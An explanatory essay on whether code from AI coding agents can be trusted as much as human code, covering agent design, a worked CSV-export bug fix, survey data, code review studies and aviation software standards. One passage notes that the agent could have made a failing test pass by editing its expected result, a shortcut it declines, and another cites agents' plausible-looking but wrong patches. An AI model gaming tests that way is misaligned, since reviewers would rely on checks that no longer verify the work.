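# Why AI-written code must be trusted at least as much as human-written code before AI can replace software engineers

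## What is an AI software engineer, and what does it mean to trust code?

An AI software engineer is a program that takes on a software task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and returns a finished change to the code, much as a human engineer would. In March 2024, Cognition Labs announced Devin, which it described as an AI software engineer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic followed with their own. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that software projects had already accepted hundreds of thousands of changes from such programs.

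Whether these programs can take over the work of human engineers depends on whether people can rely on their code, as well as on how much of it they produce. People rely on code when they run a payroll with it, for example, or build more code on top of it. Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Software Engineer* that deployment will succeed only if the code earns at least as much trust as human engineering practice has built up. Judging that argument requires knowing how the programs work, what happens to code before anyone uses it, and what "trust" means here.

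### From language model to coding agent

Every such program is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned to continue text from enormous amounts of writing, including program code. When a user asks for a function that sorts a list of dates, the model writes it one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. After this initial training, developers train the model further on tasks that a computer can grade. Programming suits this well because a computer can immediately check whether code compiles and passes its tests. The resulting models often write very good code. But an LLM on its own only produces text, so it cannot run what it has written or open the rest of the project to see whether the function already exists there.

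A coding agent removes that limit. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts chatbots, which answer, with agents, which can inspect files, execute commands and change things on the user's behalf. The agent is a wrapper around the LLM. The wrapper sends the model the task and a list of available tools, such as a file search, an editor and a command line. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The wrapper carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which outputs the next request. This loop may run for a few minutes or for many hours, until the model indicates that the task is finished.

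The order of the steps isn't set beforehand, so two runs on the same task may take different routes. Roychoudhury and colleagues treat the degree of autonomy as a design choice. RepairAgent, an early research system, follows a chart of the stages a human developer goes through and makes only some tools available at each stage. SWE-agent gives the model tools for moving around the files but doesn't prescribe the steps. Roychoudhury and colleagues also count Agentless as an AI software engineer, even though it has no autonomy and leads an LLM through a set routine of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair.

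Hassan and colleagues divide AI programming help into levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. At level 1, the software completes the word or line a programmer is typing. At level 2, it writes a block of code from a description. At level 3, it takes a goal, such as "add a caching layer", then works out and makes the changes needed across many files. Devin, Claude Code and Codex aim at level 3. Trust becomes a practical problem at this level because no one watches the code being written, though people may still read it afterwards. *Agentic Programming* (2026), a page on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes this way of working from "vibe coding", in which people forget that the code exists.

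The term "AI software engineer" usually means a coding agent that receives a task as an engineer would and must deliver a finished change. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) define it more narrowly in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*. They would not use the term for an agent that only codes, because engineers also negotiate requirements and answer for decisions.

### One small change, from bug report to release

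Suppose a web application stores a firm's customer list and can export it as a CSV file, a plain text file in which commas separate the columns. A user reports that whenever a company's name contains a comma, as in "Hart, Bell Ltd", everything after the comma in that row moves one column to the right.

The project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the code, assigns the report to a coding agent. The agent searches the project for the word "export", opens the file that turns up and finds this line:

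`row = name + "," + email + "," + city`

The line joins three pieces of text with commas, and nothing marks a comma inside a name as part of the name. To confirm this, the agent writes a short script that exports Hart, Bell Ltd and gets four columns instead of three. It then edits the line to put quotation marks around the name, the usual way to protect a comma in a CSV file. A set of edits like this to existing code is called a patch.

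Next the agent runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The part of a test that specifies the correct result is called its test oracle. One old test now fails because its oracle specifies the name Ann Lee without quotation marks, while the patched code puts them around every name. Either the patch is wrong or the oracle is out of date, and the failure alone does not show which. The agent could make the test pass by editing the expected result. It changes the patch instead, so that only names with a comma get quotation marks. It also adds a test for the name Hart, Bell Ltd., and the whole suite then passes.

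The agent then opens a pull request: it submits the patch, with a description, for review before the patch joins the main code. A server repeats the tests and adds static analysis, an automatic inspection of the code for faults without running it. After that comes code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change. The reviewer notices a case that no test covers. A company that writes its name as "Lucky" Hart, Bell Ltd, with quotation marks of its own, would still break the file. The agent responds by throwing out its home-made quoting and calling the CSV module that comes with the Python language, which deals with both problems:

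`writer.writerow([name, email, city])`

The reviewer approves the pull request, and the maintainer merges it into the main code. Some days later, the change reaches users in a release. If it causes problems, the maintainer can revert it with another change that undoes it.

A specification states what a program should do in general. Nobody in this story wrote one for the export, though a short one would be enough: reading the exported file back in must give exactly the customers that were exported. The tests check this for a handful of customers. Formal verification would establish it for every possible list of customers, using a proof that a machine checks against a specification written in logic. Roychoudhury and colleagues note that proving programs correct has historically been very hard, and a project like this one would probably not have attempted it for a CSV export.

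### Trust and trustworthiness

By the release, many people are relying on that one line. The reviewer relied on the tests for the ordinary cases, the maintainer relied on the reviewer, and the users, who will never see the code, rely on all of them.

Aleti and colleagues distinguish trust, a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system in a given setting, from trustworthiness, the set of properties that justify that reliance. Trustworthiness is a property of the code or its author, human or machine, while trust depends on the person relying on it. People can therefore trust code that is not trustworthy, or distrust code that is.

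If the maintainer had merged the patch as soon as all the tests passed, before any review, that trust would have been misplaced, because the code still broke on names with quotation marks. This is a realistic mistake. Hassan and colleagues cite a re-examination of agents' patches on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports in real projects. Of the fixes that had looked plausible, 29.6% turned out under stricter testing to be wrong or to have changed the software's behaviour for the worse. Those agents are now old, so the figure should not be used as an estimate for today's agents, but it does show how often a seemingly good reason to trust code could mislead.

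Suppose instead that the maintainer closes the finished pull request unread because an agent wrote it. The line was correct, but the export stays broken, and an engineer may spend an afternoon writing the same line again. Aleti and colleagues trace this misplaced distrust to opacity, since people may refuse a trustworthy system when they cannot understand its behaviour or intentions. If the agent had submitted the same line with no explanation and no new test, the code would have been just as good, but the reviewer would have had much less reason to accept it. Misplaced distrust is probably harder to count than misplaced trust, because people complain about bad code after it is merged but have little record of the good code they refused.

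How much evidence is enough to trust code depends on how people will use it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the same patch in two settings. In the first, a developer reads the patch before accepting it. Its correctness and fit with the surrounding code matter most, and the developer will catch problems with either. In the second, an agent commits the patch without review. The consequences of failure then matter more, because nobody will notice a subtle error until the software fails in use. The agent's consistency also matters more, because the same agent will make the next such decision alone. A sensible person would therefore ask for more evidence in the second setting.

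Their title alludes to a lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who pointed out that anyone who runs a program also relies on the tools that translated it into machine instructions, and on the tools that built those tools. V and colleagues see the same pattern when several agents work in a chain. One agent drafts a design, a developer approves it, and another agent writes code from it. The developer never goes back to the design, and so continues to rely on the agent that drafted it. The code now depends on the design's assumptions, including any that did no harm while the design was under discussion.

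### What trustworthy code has to be

The most obvious property is correctness, meaning that the code does what it should. V and colleagues, drawing on Roychoudhury and co-authors, also list security, performance, maintainability and compliance with the project's conventions, any of which correct code can lack.

The repaired export is an example of code that is correct but not secure. The line `writer.writerow([name, email, city])` meets the specification above for every name. If a customer registers under a name that begins with an equals sign, the export copies it exactly, and the spreadsheet program may treat it as a formula and run it when an employee opens the file. An attacker can write a formula that sends the contents of other cells to an outside address.

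Performance is how much time and computing power the code needs. A routine that looks for duplicate customers by comparing each one with every other always gives the right answer, but it makes about five thousand comparisons for a hundred customers and about half a trillion for a million. Maintainability is how easily the next engineer can understand and change the code. The agent's home-made quoting would have been hard to maintain even with the bug removed, because a later reader would have had to work out why it was there. Fit with the project means following the conventions of the surrounding code. If the application already had its own export routine, with its own way of logging errors, a new call to the CSV module would work but would still be the wrong patch.

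Researchers disagree about whether performance belongs on the list. V and colleagues leave it out, arguing that efficiency has no bearing on whether reliance is warranted. Aleti and colleagues include it because they hold that even a correct system may be untrustworthy if it is prohibitively slow. The second view seems right for code in service, since a firm cannot rely on a correct routine that freezes the application every time the customer list grows. Aleti and colleagues add that no single property guarantees trustworthiness, and that code lacking one can still be trustworthy in some settings. A script that someone will run once and delete, for instance, hardly needs to be maintainable.

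### What coding agents can do at the end of 2026

Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's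 Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

OpenAI's figures for its own research work look more modest. In September, the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish tasks without help, which EconoTimes summarised in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates also varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79%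 of the work of monitoring training runs but 25% of the work of writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

The two sets of numbers seem to conflict, because an agent that can do a week's work should be able to do more than half of an afternoon's. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the human times come from people new to the project. Everyday work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code, and much of it has no automatic check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

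A 50% horizon is the wrong number for deciding whether to merge a patch. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, an agent running the older model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team can't use an average success rate to predict which group its own task belongs to, and so whether to rely on the agent for it.

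## What is the argument that trust must come before replacement?

A team that cannot predict which tasks an agent will get right needs another reason to rely on the agent's work. Roychoudhury and colleagues discuss where that reason could come from in a short opinion piece, which they posted in February 2025 and published in revised form in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. They argue that deploying AI software engineers successfully requires trust "equal to or even greater than" the trust that human-driven software engineering has established.

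Deploying an AI agent is a smaller step than replacing engineers with one. They began by asking how generated and hand-written code can coexist, and in the future they describe, developers still vet an agent's work wherever needed. Under replacement, engineers would no longer do that vetting. A firm that needs a certain level of trust before it lets an agent write code for an engineer to read will presumably need more before it removes the engineer. The argument that trust must come first is therefore stronger for replacement than for deployment.

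### From programming at scale to programming with trust

In the 1950s, a program in a high-level language might be a few lines long. The largest programs today have hundreds of millions of lines. According to Roychoudhury and colleagues, software engineering was mainly concerned, for most of the time in between, with how to divide a large program into modules, give them to different teams and still end up with something that works. In *Agentic AI for Software*, Roychoudhury (2026) illustrated the growth in size with a 1972 program that prints "hello, world". It was written in B, which allowed only four characters in a constant, so the programmer had to store the greeting as "hell", "o, w" and "orld". The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has about 30 million lines. Roychoudhury called this period "programming at scale" and put its length at about fifty years. He gave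 the length of the next period, "programming with trust", as X.

Suppose the firm with the customer list wants an export, a search for duplicate customers and a new login page. Three agents can produce in an afternoon what might once have taken three engineers a week, working on one module each. The maintainer, who wrote none of the code, then has to decide whether the parts can go into the application. Roychoudhury and colleagues describe this as a move from writing code to assembling it from parts that are machine-generated or come from other possibly untrustworthy sources. The hard part is then judging how far the assembled code can be relied on.

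Programmers have built applications from strangers' libraries for decades, so AI-written code is less of a break with the past than the slogan suggests. V and colleagues treat agents' models and prompts as additions to that older dependence on outside code. It does seem new that a project's own code, which nobody else uses, can now come from an outside source too. Thousands of other users find and report faults in a popular library, while a firm's new login page is tested only by the firm's own users.

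Size still matters, since the amount of code agents write is part of what makes it hard to trust. The published version, *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2026), seems to allow for this. In 2025 the four had written that programming with trust would be at least as important as programming at scale, and perhaps more so. The 2026 article predicts, slightly more mildly, that the emphasis will be on both and increasingly on trust.

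### Why people trust a colleague's code

Roychoudhury and colleagues concede that people write bugs and security holes too. They say human code is still trusted more, partly because of what they call "passing the blame", which means that someone can be held responsible if an engineer's patch breaks the export. The engineer can also give feedback, for example by explaining why the code puts quotation marks around some names and not others. And maintainers often accept a patch partly because its author has a good reputation in the organisation.

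They add that this does not always hold, because developers leave. This qualification matters more than they acknowledge. Old programs contain code whose developers left years ago, yet firms still use it to run their payrolls. People must therefore trust old code mostly for other reasons, such as the tests around it or the years it has run without trouble. Having an author who can answer for the code probably matters most when the code is new, which is also when a maintainer has to decide whether to merge it.

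The table that the four added for publication covers more ground. Ray and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Agentic AI SE*, a set of slides for a workshop, list its contents:

| Kind of factor | Entries |
|---|---|
| Technical: what trust requires | Correctness, security, performance, maintainability, compliance |
| Technical: how to achieve it | Reviewing and testing, profiling, dependency analysis, static analysis, metrics |
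| Human | Explainability and transparency, team practice, bias and ethics, collaboration, familiarity, over-reliance, experience mismatch |

Profiling measures where a program spends its time. Dependency analysis examines the outside packages the program relies on, and metrics are numerical measures of the code, such as the number of branches in a function. The technical entries fit together fairly well. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether the search for duplicates is fast enough can profile it.

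The human entries are more mixed, since some bear on whether the code is trustworthy and others only on whether people trust it. Explanations can give a reviewer a real reason to accept a patch. Familiarity makes people readier to accept one, whether or not they have a reason. Over-reliance occurs when people are readier to accept patches than the evidence justifies, so a team would want less of it. Blame and reputation have no entries of their own, though they make up much of the explanation in the 2025 text.

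### The argument step by step

The article is an essay, and its steps are spread over several pages. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. People rely on code only if they have grounds to expect that it will work, or that someone will put it right if it doesn't.
2. For human-written code, these grounds come partly from checks, such as tests and review, and partly from an author who has a reputation, can answer questions and can take the blame.
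3. Generating code supplies neither. A language model has not run what it has written, and it has no standing in the organisation to lose.
4. AI-written code needs grounds at least as strong as those for human-written code.
5. AI-written code therefore needs more checking than human-written code, enough to make up for the missing author.

The extra checking that Roychoudhury and colleagues have in mind ranges from automatically generated tests to formal proofs. They want agents to do much of it themselves, so their essay on trust discusses at length how agents use tools.

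That complicates the third step, which is true of a bare language model but only partly true of an agent. The agent that repaired the CSV export supplied its own checks and, in a way, answered the reviewer's questions. An agent could even acquire a reputation, since a model that has written a hundred thousand patches has a longer record than any engineer, although that record may not be a reliable guide to a new version of the model. But an agent can't take the blame for its code at all.

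The last step depends on the essay's unstated assumption that checks can substitute for an author. Checks make a failure less likely, while an author who knows the code makes a failure quicker to repair. Sometimes one can compensate for the other. Suppose the engineer who wrote the export could repair a fault in two hours, and someone who has never seen the code would need eight. An AI-written export that fails just as often would then take four times as many hours to repair. It would have to fail a quarter as often for the repair hours to be equal, and more checking is a sensible way to achieve that.

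More checking can make up for much of what a human author provides, but probably not all of it. It works less well as a substitute for having someone to blame. If the application leaks its customers' data, the customers will want someone to answer for it, even if checking has made such leaks rare.

Checking an agent's patches can also raise trust without making the agent more capable. Roychoudhury asks whether people who use a tool that solves 20% of problems must examine and reject wrong patches for the other 80%. The proposed solution is a second agent that reviews the first one's work. The system forwards a patch only if this reviewer judges both the patch and its test to be correct. Suppose the coding agent patches a hundred bugs and gets twenty right, and the reviewer accepts sixteen of the correct patches and four of the wrong ones. The developer then reads twenty patches instead of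 a hundred, and 80% of them are correct.

The two agents together fix sixteen bugs, compared with twenty for the coding agent alone, but the developer has far better reason to trust the patches they deliver. Ray and Roychoudhury report that participants in a January 2026 roundtable also held that an agent's precision (the share of the patches it delivers that are right) matters more than its recall (the share of the possible right patches that it delivers). But someone has to establish how good the reviewing agent is on tasks like the team's own.

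### A prediction and a norm

The claim that successful deployment requires trust can be read in two ways. It may be a prediction that developers who distrust AI software engineers will be slow to adopt them, or a norm that firms should wait to adopt them until there are good grounds for trust. Roychoudhury and colleagues switch between these readings without saying so. They are explaining behaviour when they ask what is holding people back from adopting generative AI, but when they recommend proofs and static checkers against vulnerable code, they are saying what a team ought to have before it relies on the code.

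A team can behave as predicted even when the norm doesn't justify its behavior. If a team is so impressed by its new agent that it merges everything unread, its high trust and fast adoption fit the prediction, but by the norm it has made a serious mistake. If a team refuses an excellent agent out of prejudice, that also fits the prediction, but the norm gives it no reason to refuse. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025) warns against both mistakes.

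In the 2025 text, Roychoudhury and colleagues write that AI software engineers have a greater need for quality assurance "until they become commonplace". That phrase fits only the prediction. If the obstacle is unease about something new, familiarity will remove it. But using agents at every firm in the country would not by itself make any patch more correct. Under the norm, such wide use could justify less checking only if it produced a good track record.

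Roychoudhury and colleagues offer weak evidence for the prediction. They cite a January 2025 *Forbes* column by the behavioural scientist Lindsay Kohler, and take from it that trust is the key barrier to adopting generative AI. Kohler was writing about workplaces in general, and in the headline blamed slow adoption on "a lack of vision". Roychoudhury and colleagues then make a more specific claim of their own, that in programming the resistance comes from developers and not from management. Surveys of developers can at least test this claim.

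Some people support the norm without sharing the prediction's focus on how fast AI is adopted. Aleti and colleagues, including Ray, want AI software engineers designed to enable appropriate trust, which may mean less trust than people now have. In *Trust Factory*, Beck, a programmer known for the method called extreme programming, recommends slowing AI-assisted development down, first of all to make sure the software works, and also to improve its structure and give people more occasions to talk to each other. Beck thinks teams end up going faster this way, which makes waiting a matter of self-interest as well as prudence, but this advice is based on experience and Beck offers no measurements.

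### What developers use and what they trust

IBM's *What is agentic engineering?* reports that in the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI in their programming or intended to. Yet 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, more than trusted it. These figures add up to 130%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 30% used or planned to use tools whose accuracy they distrusted.

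Use kept growing afterwards, as the rapid growth of Codex in 2026 shows, but doubts remain common. Sonar's *AI coding trust gap* reports that nearly all the developers in its own survey had doubts about whether AI code works correctly. Sonar has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells tools for checking code and announced in February 2025 that it was buying AutoCodeRover, an agent that Roychoudhury helped to create. Still, the result agrees with Stack Overflow's.

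Distrust has not kept developers away from AI code, but use may well have grown even faster if they had trusted it more. In *Why engineers lose trust in AI-coding tools* (2026), LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes how this could happen. A bad first experience spreads through a team, a respected engineer gives an opinion of the tool, and colleagues gradually adopt that opinion and keep it long after the tool has improved. This is a plausible way for distrust to slow adoption, but it also makes trust harder to restore by improving the tool. Opinions formed this way spread faster than performance data, and a team that has stopped looking at a tool won't notice that its code now comes with better tests.

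A better defense of the prediction is that supervised use is not replacement. Stack Overflow's *Closing the developer AI trust gap* (2026) equates developers' trust with their willingness to put AI-generated code into production with minimal human review. By that standard, a developer who has an agent write a patch and then reads every line hasn't trusted the agent much, and is relying on the reading instead. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) similarly warns researchers not to infer appropriate trust in generated code from its acceptance. Developers can therefore use AI heavily while trusting it little, just as an editor can print a reporter's stories every week and check every quotation in them.

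In 2025, Roychoudhury and colleagues distinguished code generation and completion, which they called prevalent, from fully automated AI software engineering, which industry had not yet widely deployed. They kept that distinction in the published version of their paper. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a research centre at the University of California, makes the distinction more precise. Under "code autonomy", AI designs and writes the software, while people choose the task, review the pull request, supervise the testing and approve the release. Under "pipeline autonomy", AI also tests, audits and deploys the software, and people judge how it behaves without reading the code. Most of the use that developers report could be code autonomy or much less, since Stack Overflow's 84% includes people who only accept an occasional completed line. The prediction is then that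 distrust will keep firms from adopting pipeline autonomy.

The argument assumes that the supervision happens. In Sonar's survey, only 48% of developers said they always checked AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it to the project's history. Some of the unchecked code will be trivial, and a colleague or an automatic test may still catch a fault before the code reaches anyone. But if nearly everyone doubts the code and only about half always check it, doubt doesn't reliably lead to caution. One reason may be the effort involved, since 38% found AI-generated code harder to review than their colleagues' code.

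This counts against even the narrower form of the prediction, because it suggests that people may drift into unsupervised use without ever deciding to trust the code. A firm under pressure to ship could reach pipeline autonomy the same way, by skipping one review after another. The same figures support the norm, because hardly anyone would need to be told to wait if distrust reliably stopped people from relying on code they had not checked.

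The reply may also make the prediction unfalsifiable. If anyone who adopts an agent counts as merely supervising it, no amount of adoption could show that distrust had failed to slow replacement. To be testable, the prediction has to concern something measurable, such as the share of merged changes that no person has read. If that share rose steeply while developers' confidence in the code stayed the same, that would count against the prediction. The prediction would gain support if more confident teams merged a larger share of changes unread than less confident teams using the same agent for similar work.

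Even a finding of that kind would leave the cause uncertain. Developers may keep supervising agents simply because agents still fail too often, and the success rates that OpenAI estimated for October 2026 would justify much of that supervision. Such distrust accurately reflects the agents' record and should fade as the record improves, so trust would not be a separate barrier. The claim by Roychoudhury and colleagues is most interesting when the code is good but developers still hesitate to rely on it because they lack evidence that it is.

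Habit is another possible cause. In Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026), one developer says they are reluctant to take up AI programming because they are faster in a familiar editor, a reason unrelated to the quality of the AI's code. Ray and Roychoudhury themselves wrote in their June 2026 slides that the challenges of putting agents into production include "trust of course, but could be more".

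Trust may also develop through use. GitLab (2026), which sells a software development platform, concluded from interviews and other research with users that trust in agents builds gradually through small experiences, such as when an agent asks before taking a risky step or remembers what a user told it earlier. If so, people need to use agents to trust them, and a rule that adoption should wait for trust would never let anyone begin. Requiring trust first is more workable if the requirement applies separately to each reduction in supervision. A team could let an agent write patches that an engineer always reads, count the faulty ones of each kind, and stop reading a kind only when its count is low enough. Only 48% of developers always check AI-written code, so many teams' counts would be incomplete.

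## What makes people trust code written by other people?

People sometimes trust code because they trust its author, but most people who use a program couldn't name anyone who wrote it. They rely, usually without knowing it, on a series of checks that starts with the author's own tests and continues after release. Every check misses some faults, and the number that get past all of them varies widely between organisations.

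### Tests and static analysis

Once someone has written a test for the name "Hart, Bell Ltd", a server can run it automatically on every later change, so tests are especially good at catching new patches that break old features. But they miss cases nobody thought to try. The agent's first CSV patch passed the whole suite and still broke on names with quotation marks, because no test included one.

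Teams often judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. High coverage can mislead. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide for aviation engineers, give an example built around a line like this:

`if x > 1 and y = 0 then z = z / x`

A single test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the whole line, so the line counts as covered. Suppose the programmer typed "or" where the requirements call for "and". The test still passes, because both conditions are true and the division happens either way. Coverage also doesn't detect missing code. If the programmer forgot a requirement, tests written from the code can reach 100% coverage without anyone noticing.

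Static analysis finds suspicious patterns, such as a variable used before it has a value. It can examine paths that no test happens to take. But it mostly applies general rules, and no general rule specifies that this firm's export should have three columns. It also raises false alarms, which people soon learn to ignore. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, report that Google ran 110 analysers and put a "Not useful" button on each warning. Google repaired or switched off analysers that drew too many clicks, a practice Sadowski and colleagues considered critical to keeping developers' trust in the results.

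### Code review, from inspections to quick reads

Code review used to involve much more work than most pull requests get now. In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described IBM's method. About four people met: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. One of them talked the others through the work, covering every branch at least once, while everyone looked for errors. They fixed the errors later because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. Sessions lasted no more than two hours, since people found fewer errors after that. For systems software, a team inspected roughly 150 lines of code an hour.

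Fagan's best-known result comes from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testing found another eight per thousand. Acceptance testing and six months of use turned up none, so inspection had found 82% of the known errors. The project took 46.5 programmer days including the meetings, compared with the 62 predicted by Aetna's estimating software.

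This was one small program by two programmers, and the 82% excludes errors that nobody had noticed after six months. But other results also favour inspection. In a larger trial at IBM, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code given less formal walk-throughs. IfSQ's *Inspection catches 60% more errors than testing* summarises 1987 work at a NASA laboratory, where inspection found 20 to 60% more errors than testing.

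Inspections were slow and hard to schedule, and most firms now use a lighter form of review. Bacchelli and Bird studied this form at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. In their survey, 44% of managers named finding defects as the top reason for review. But only 14% of the 570 review comments they classified concerned defects. Most of those were about small logic errors, and only five comments concerned security. Another 29% suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused lines.

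Bacchelli and Bird attribute much of this gap to how well reviewers understand the code. Reviewers need to know what a change is for and what the surrounding code does to find a subtle fault, but they can spot bad formatting without knowing either. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same change.

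Code review at Google was even lighter. Sadowski and colleagues analysed nine million changes and found that the median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer. The whole review typically took less than four hours. They also asked developers about a change that a colleague had recently reviewed, and only two of the 44 who replied said the comments had found a bug.

These far lower figures can't be compared directly with Fagan's, which was the share of known errors that inspection found. The Microsoft figure is a share of comments, and the Google figure is a share of changes, many of which probably had no bug left to find. If two in 44 were typical of the roughly 20,000 changes that Google's developers commit each working day, reviewers would find about 900 bugs a day. A sample of 44 is much too small to support that number, but the calculation shows how review can be worthwhile even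 if it rarely finds a bug. Neither study counted the bugs that reviewers missed, so nobody can work out from them what share of bugs a modern review catches.

Both studies found that, besides catching faults, review helps more people understand the code. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Review also meant that more than one person would know each part. Google's records show that editing and reviewing together exposed developers to clearly more files than editing alone. At Microsoft, one manager used review to train "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts knew.

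A reviewer's understanding of a change matters for trust because authors leave, and the reviewer can then take over some of their role. When an agent writes the code, review may be the only time a person comes to understand it, so a hasty review can leave no one who understands the code, in addition to missing bugs.

### What happens after the merge

In a staged release, a firm gives a new version to a small share of its users first and watches for problems. This catches faults that depend on real data or unusual machines, but it often misses rare ones. If a new export feature fails for one customer in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 customers has only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected.

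On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once instead of releasing it in stages. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was too late for most of them. Its own investigation found that the software had tried to read a 21st value after receiving only 20. Tests had missed the mismatch partly because they allowed anything in the 21st place, so the software never needed to read that value. CrowdStrike then introduced staged release for updates of this type.

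Monitoring means recording how the software behaves in use, such as how often it crashes or how long a page takes to load, and alerting an engineer when a number looks wrong. It works well for failures that a computer can recognise. But an export that puts the city in the email column still finishes normally, so no alarm goes off and the firm finds out when a customer complains.

After a serious failure, many teams also write a post-mortem, an account of how the fault arose and why each check missed it. The team can then add a test or a rule to prevent similar failures. In Fagan's inspections, inspectors likewise studied which types of error recent inspections had found most often before they read any code. Such lists of common errors help only as long as new faults resemble old ones, and a list compiled from human errors may be a poor guide to a model's errors.

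### How much several checks catch together

People can reasonably trust code that has passed several mediocre checks, because each check catches some of the faults that earlier ones missed. Suppose a new version starts with 100 faults. Tests catch 60 and review catches half of the remaining 40, so 20 reach users. In general, if tests catch a share *t* of the faults and review catches a share *r* of the rest, the share that reaches users is (1 − *t*) × (1 − *r*), here 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A third check that caught half of the remaining 20 would leave 10.

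The formula assumes that the checks fail independently, so that reviewers are as likely to catch a fault that the tests missed as one that the tests caught. Suppose reviewers working without tests would catch 50 of the 100 faults. If all 50 are among the 60 that tests catch, review adds nothing and 40 faults reach users. If the 50 include all 40 that tests miss, no faults reach users. The same two catch rates can therefore let anywhere from 0 to 40 faults through.

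Real checks probably catch some of the same errors, but each also catches some that the others miss. About half of the errors that inspectors found at Aetna were logic errors, and most of those were omissions, which tests written from the code would tend to miss. Many of the defects that Microsoft's reviewers pointed out were corner cases, which a good test could also have caught.

Overlap between checks is most dangerous when they all share an assumption, because one mistake can then get past all of them. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance system used software from the older Ariane 4, which failed when a number related to horizontal speed grew too large for the space set aside for it. That had never happened on Ariane 4, because the older rocket gained horizontal speed more slowly. The backup computer ran the same software and failed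 in the same way. The official inquiry found that the engineers had left the new rocket's trajectory out of the software's specification and hadn't tested the guidance unit with it, and that the reviews hadn't exposed the problem.

### How aviation raises the standard with the stakes

For most software, the team decides how many checks are enough, but makers of aircraft software have to convince a regulator. They usually do this by following a standard called DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the rules. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it.

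| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, checked independently of the author | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | A significantly smaller safety margin or heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
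| D | Inconvenience, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is something the maker must show with evidence. At Level D, for example, the maker must show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs. The evidence includes the test cases, their results and records that link each requirement to its tests. From Level C upwards, the tests must also cover the detailed requirements from which programmers write the code. The biggest change from Level B to Level A is that someone other than the author must check 30 objectives instead of 18, although the total number of objectives rises by only two. This extra checking is meant to secure the independence that the calculation above assumes.

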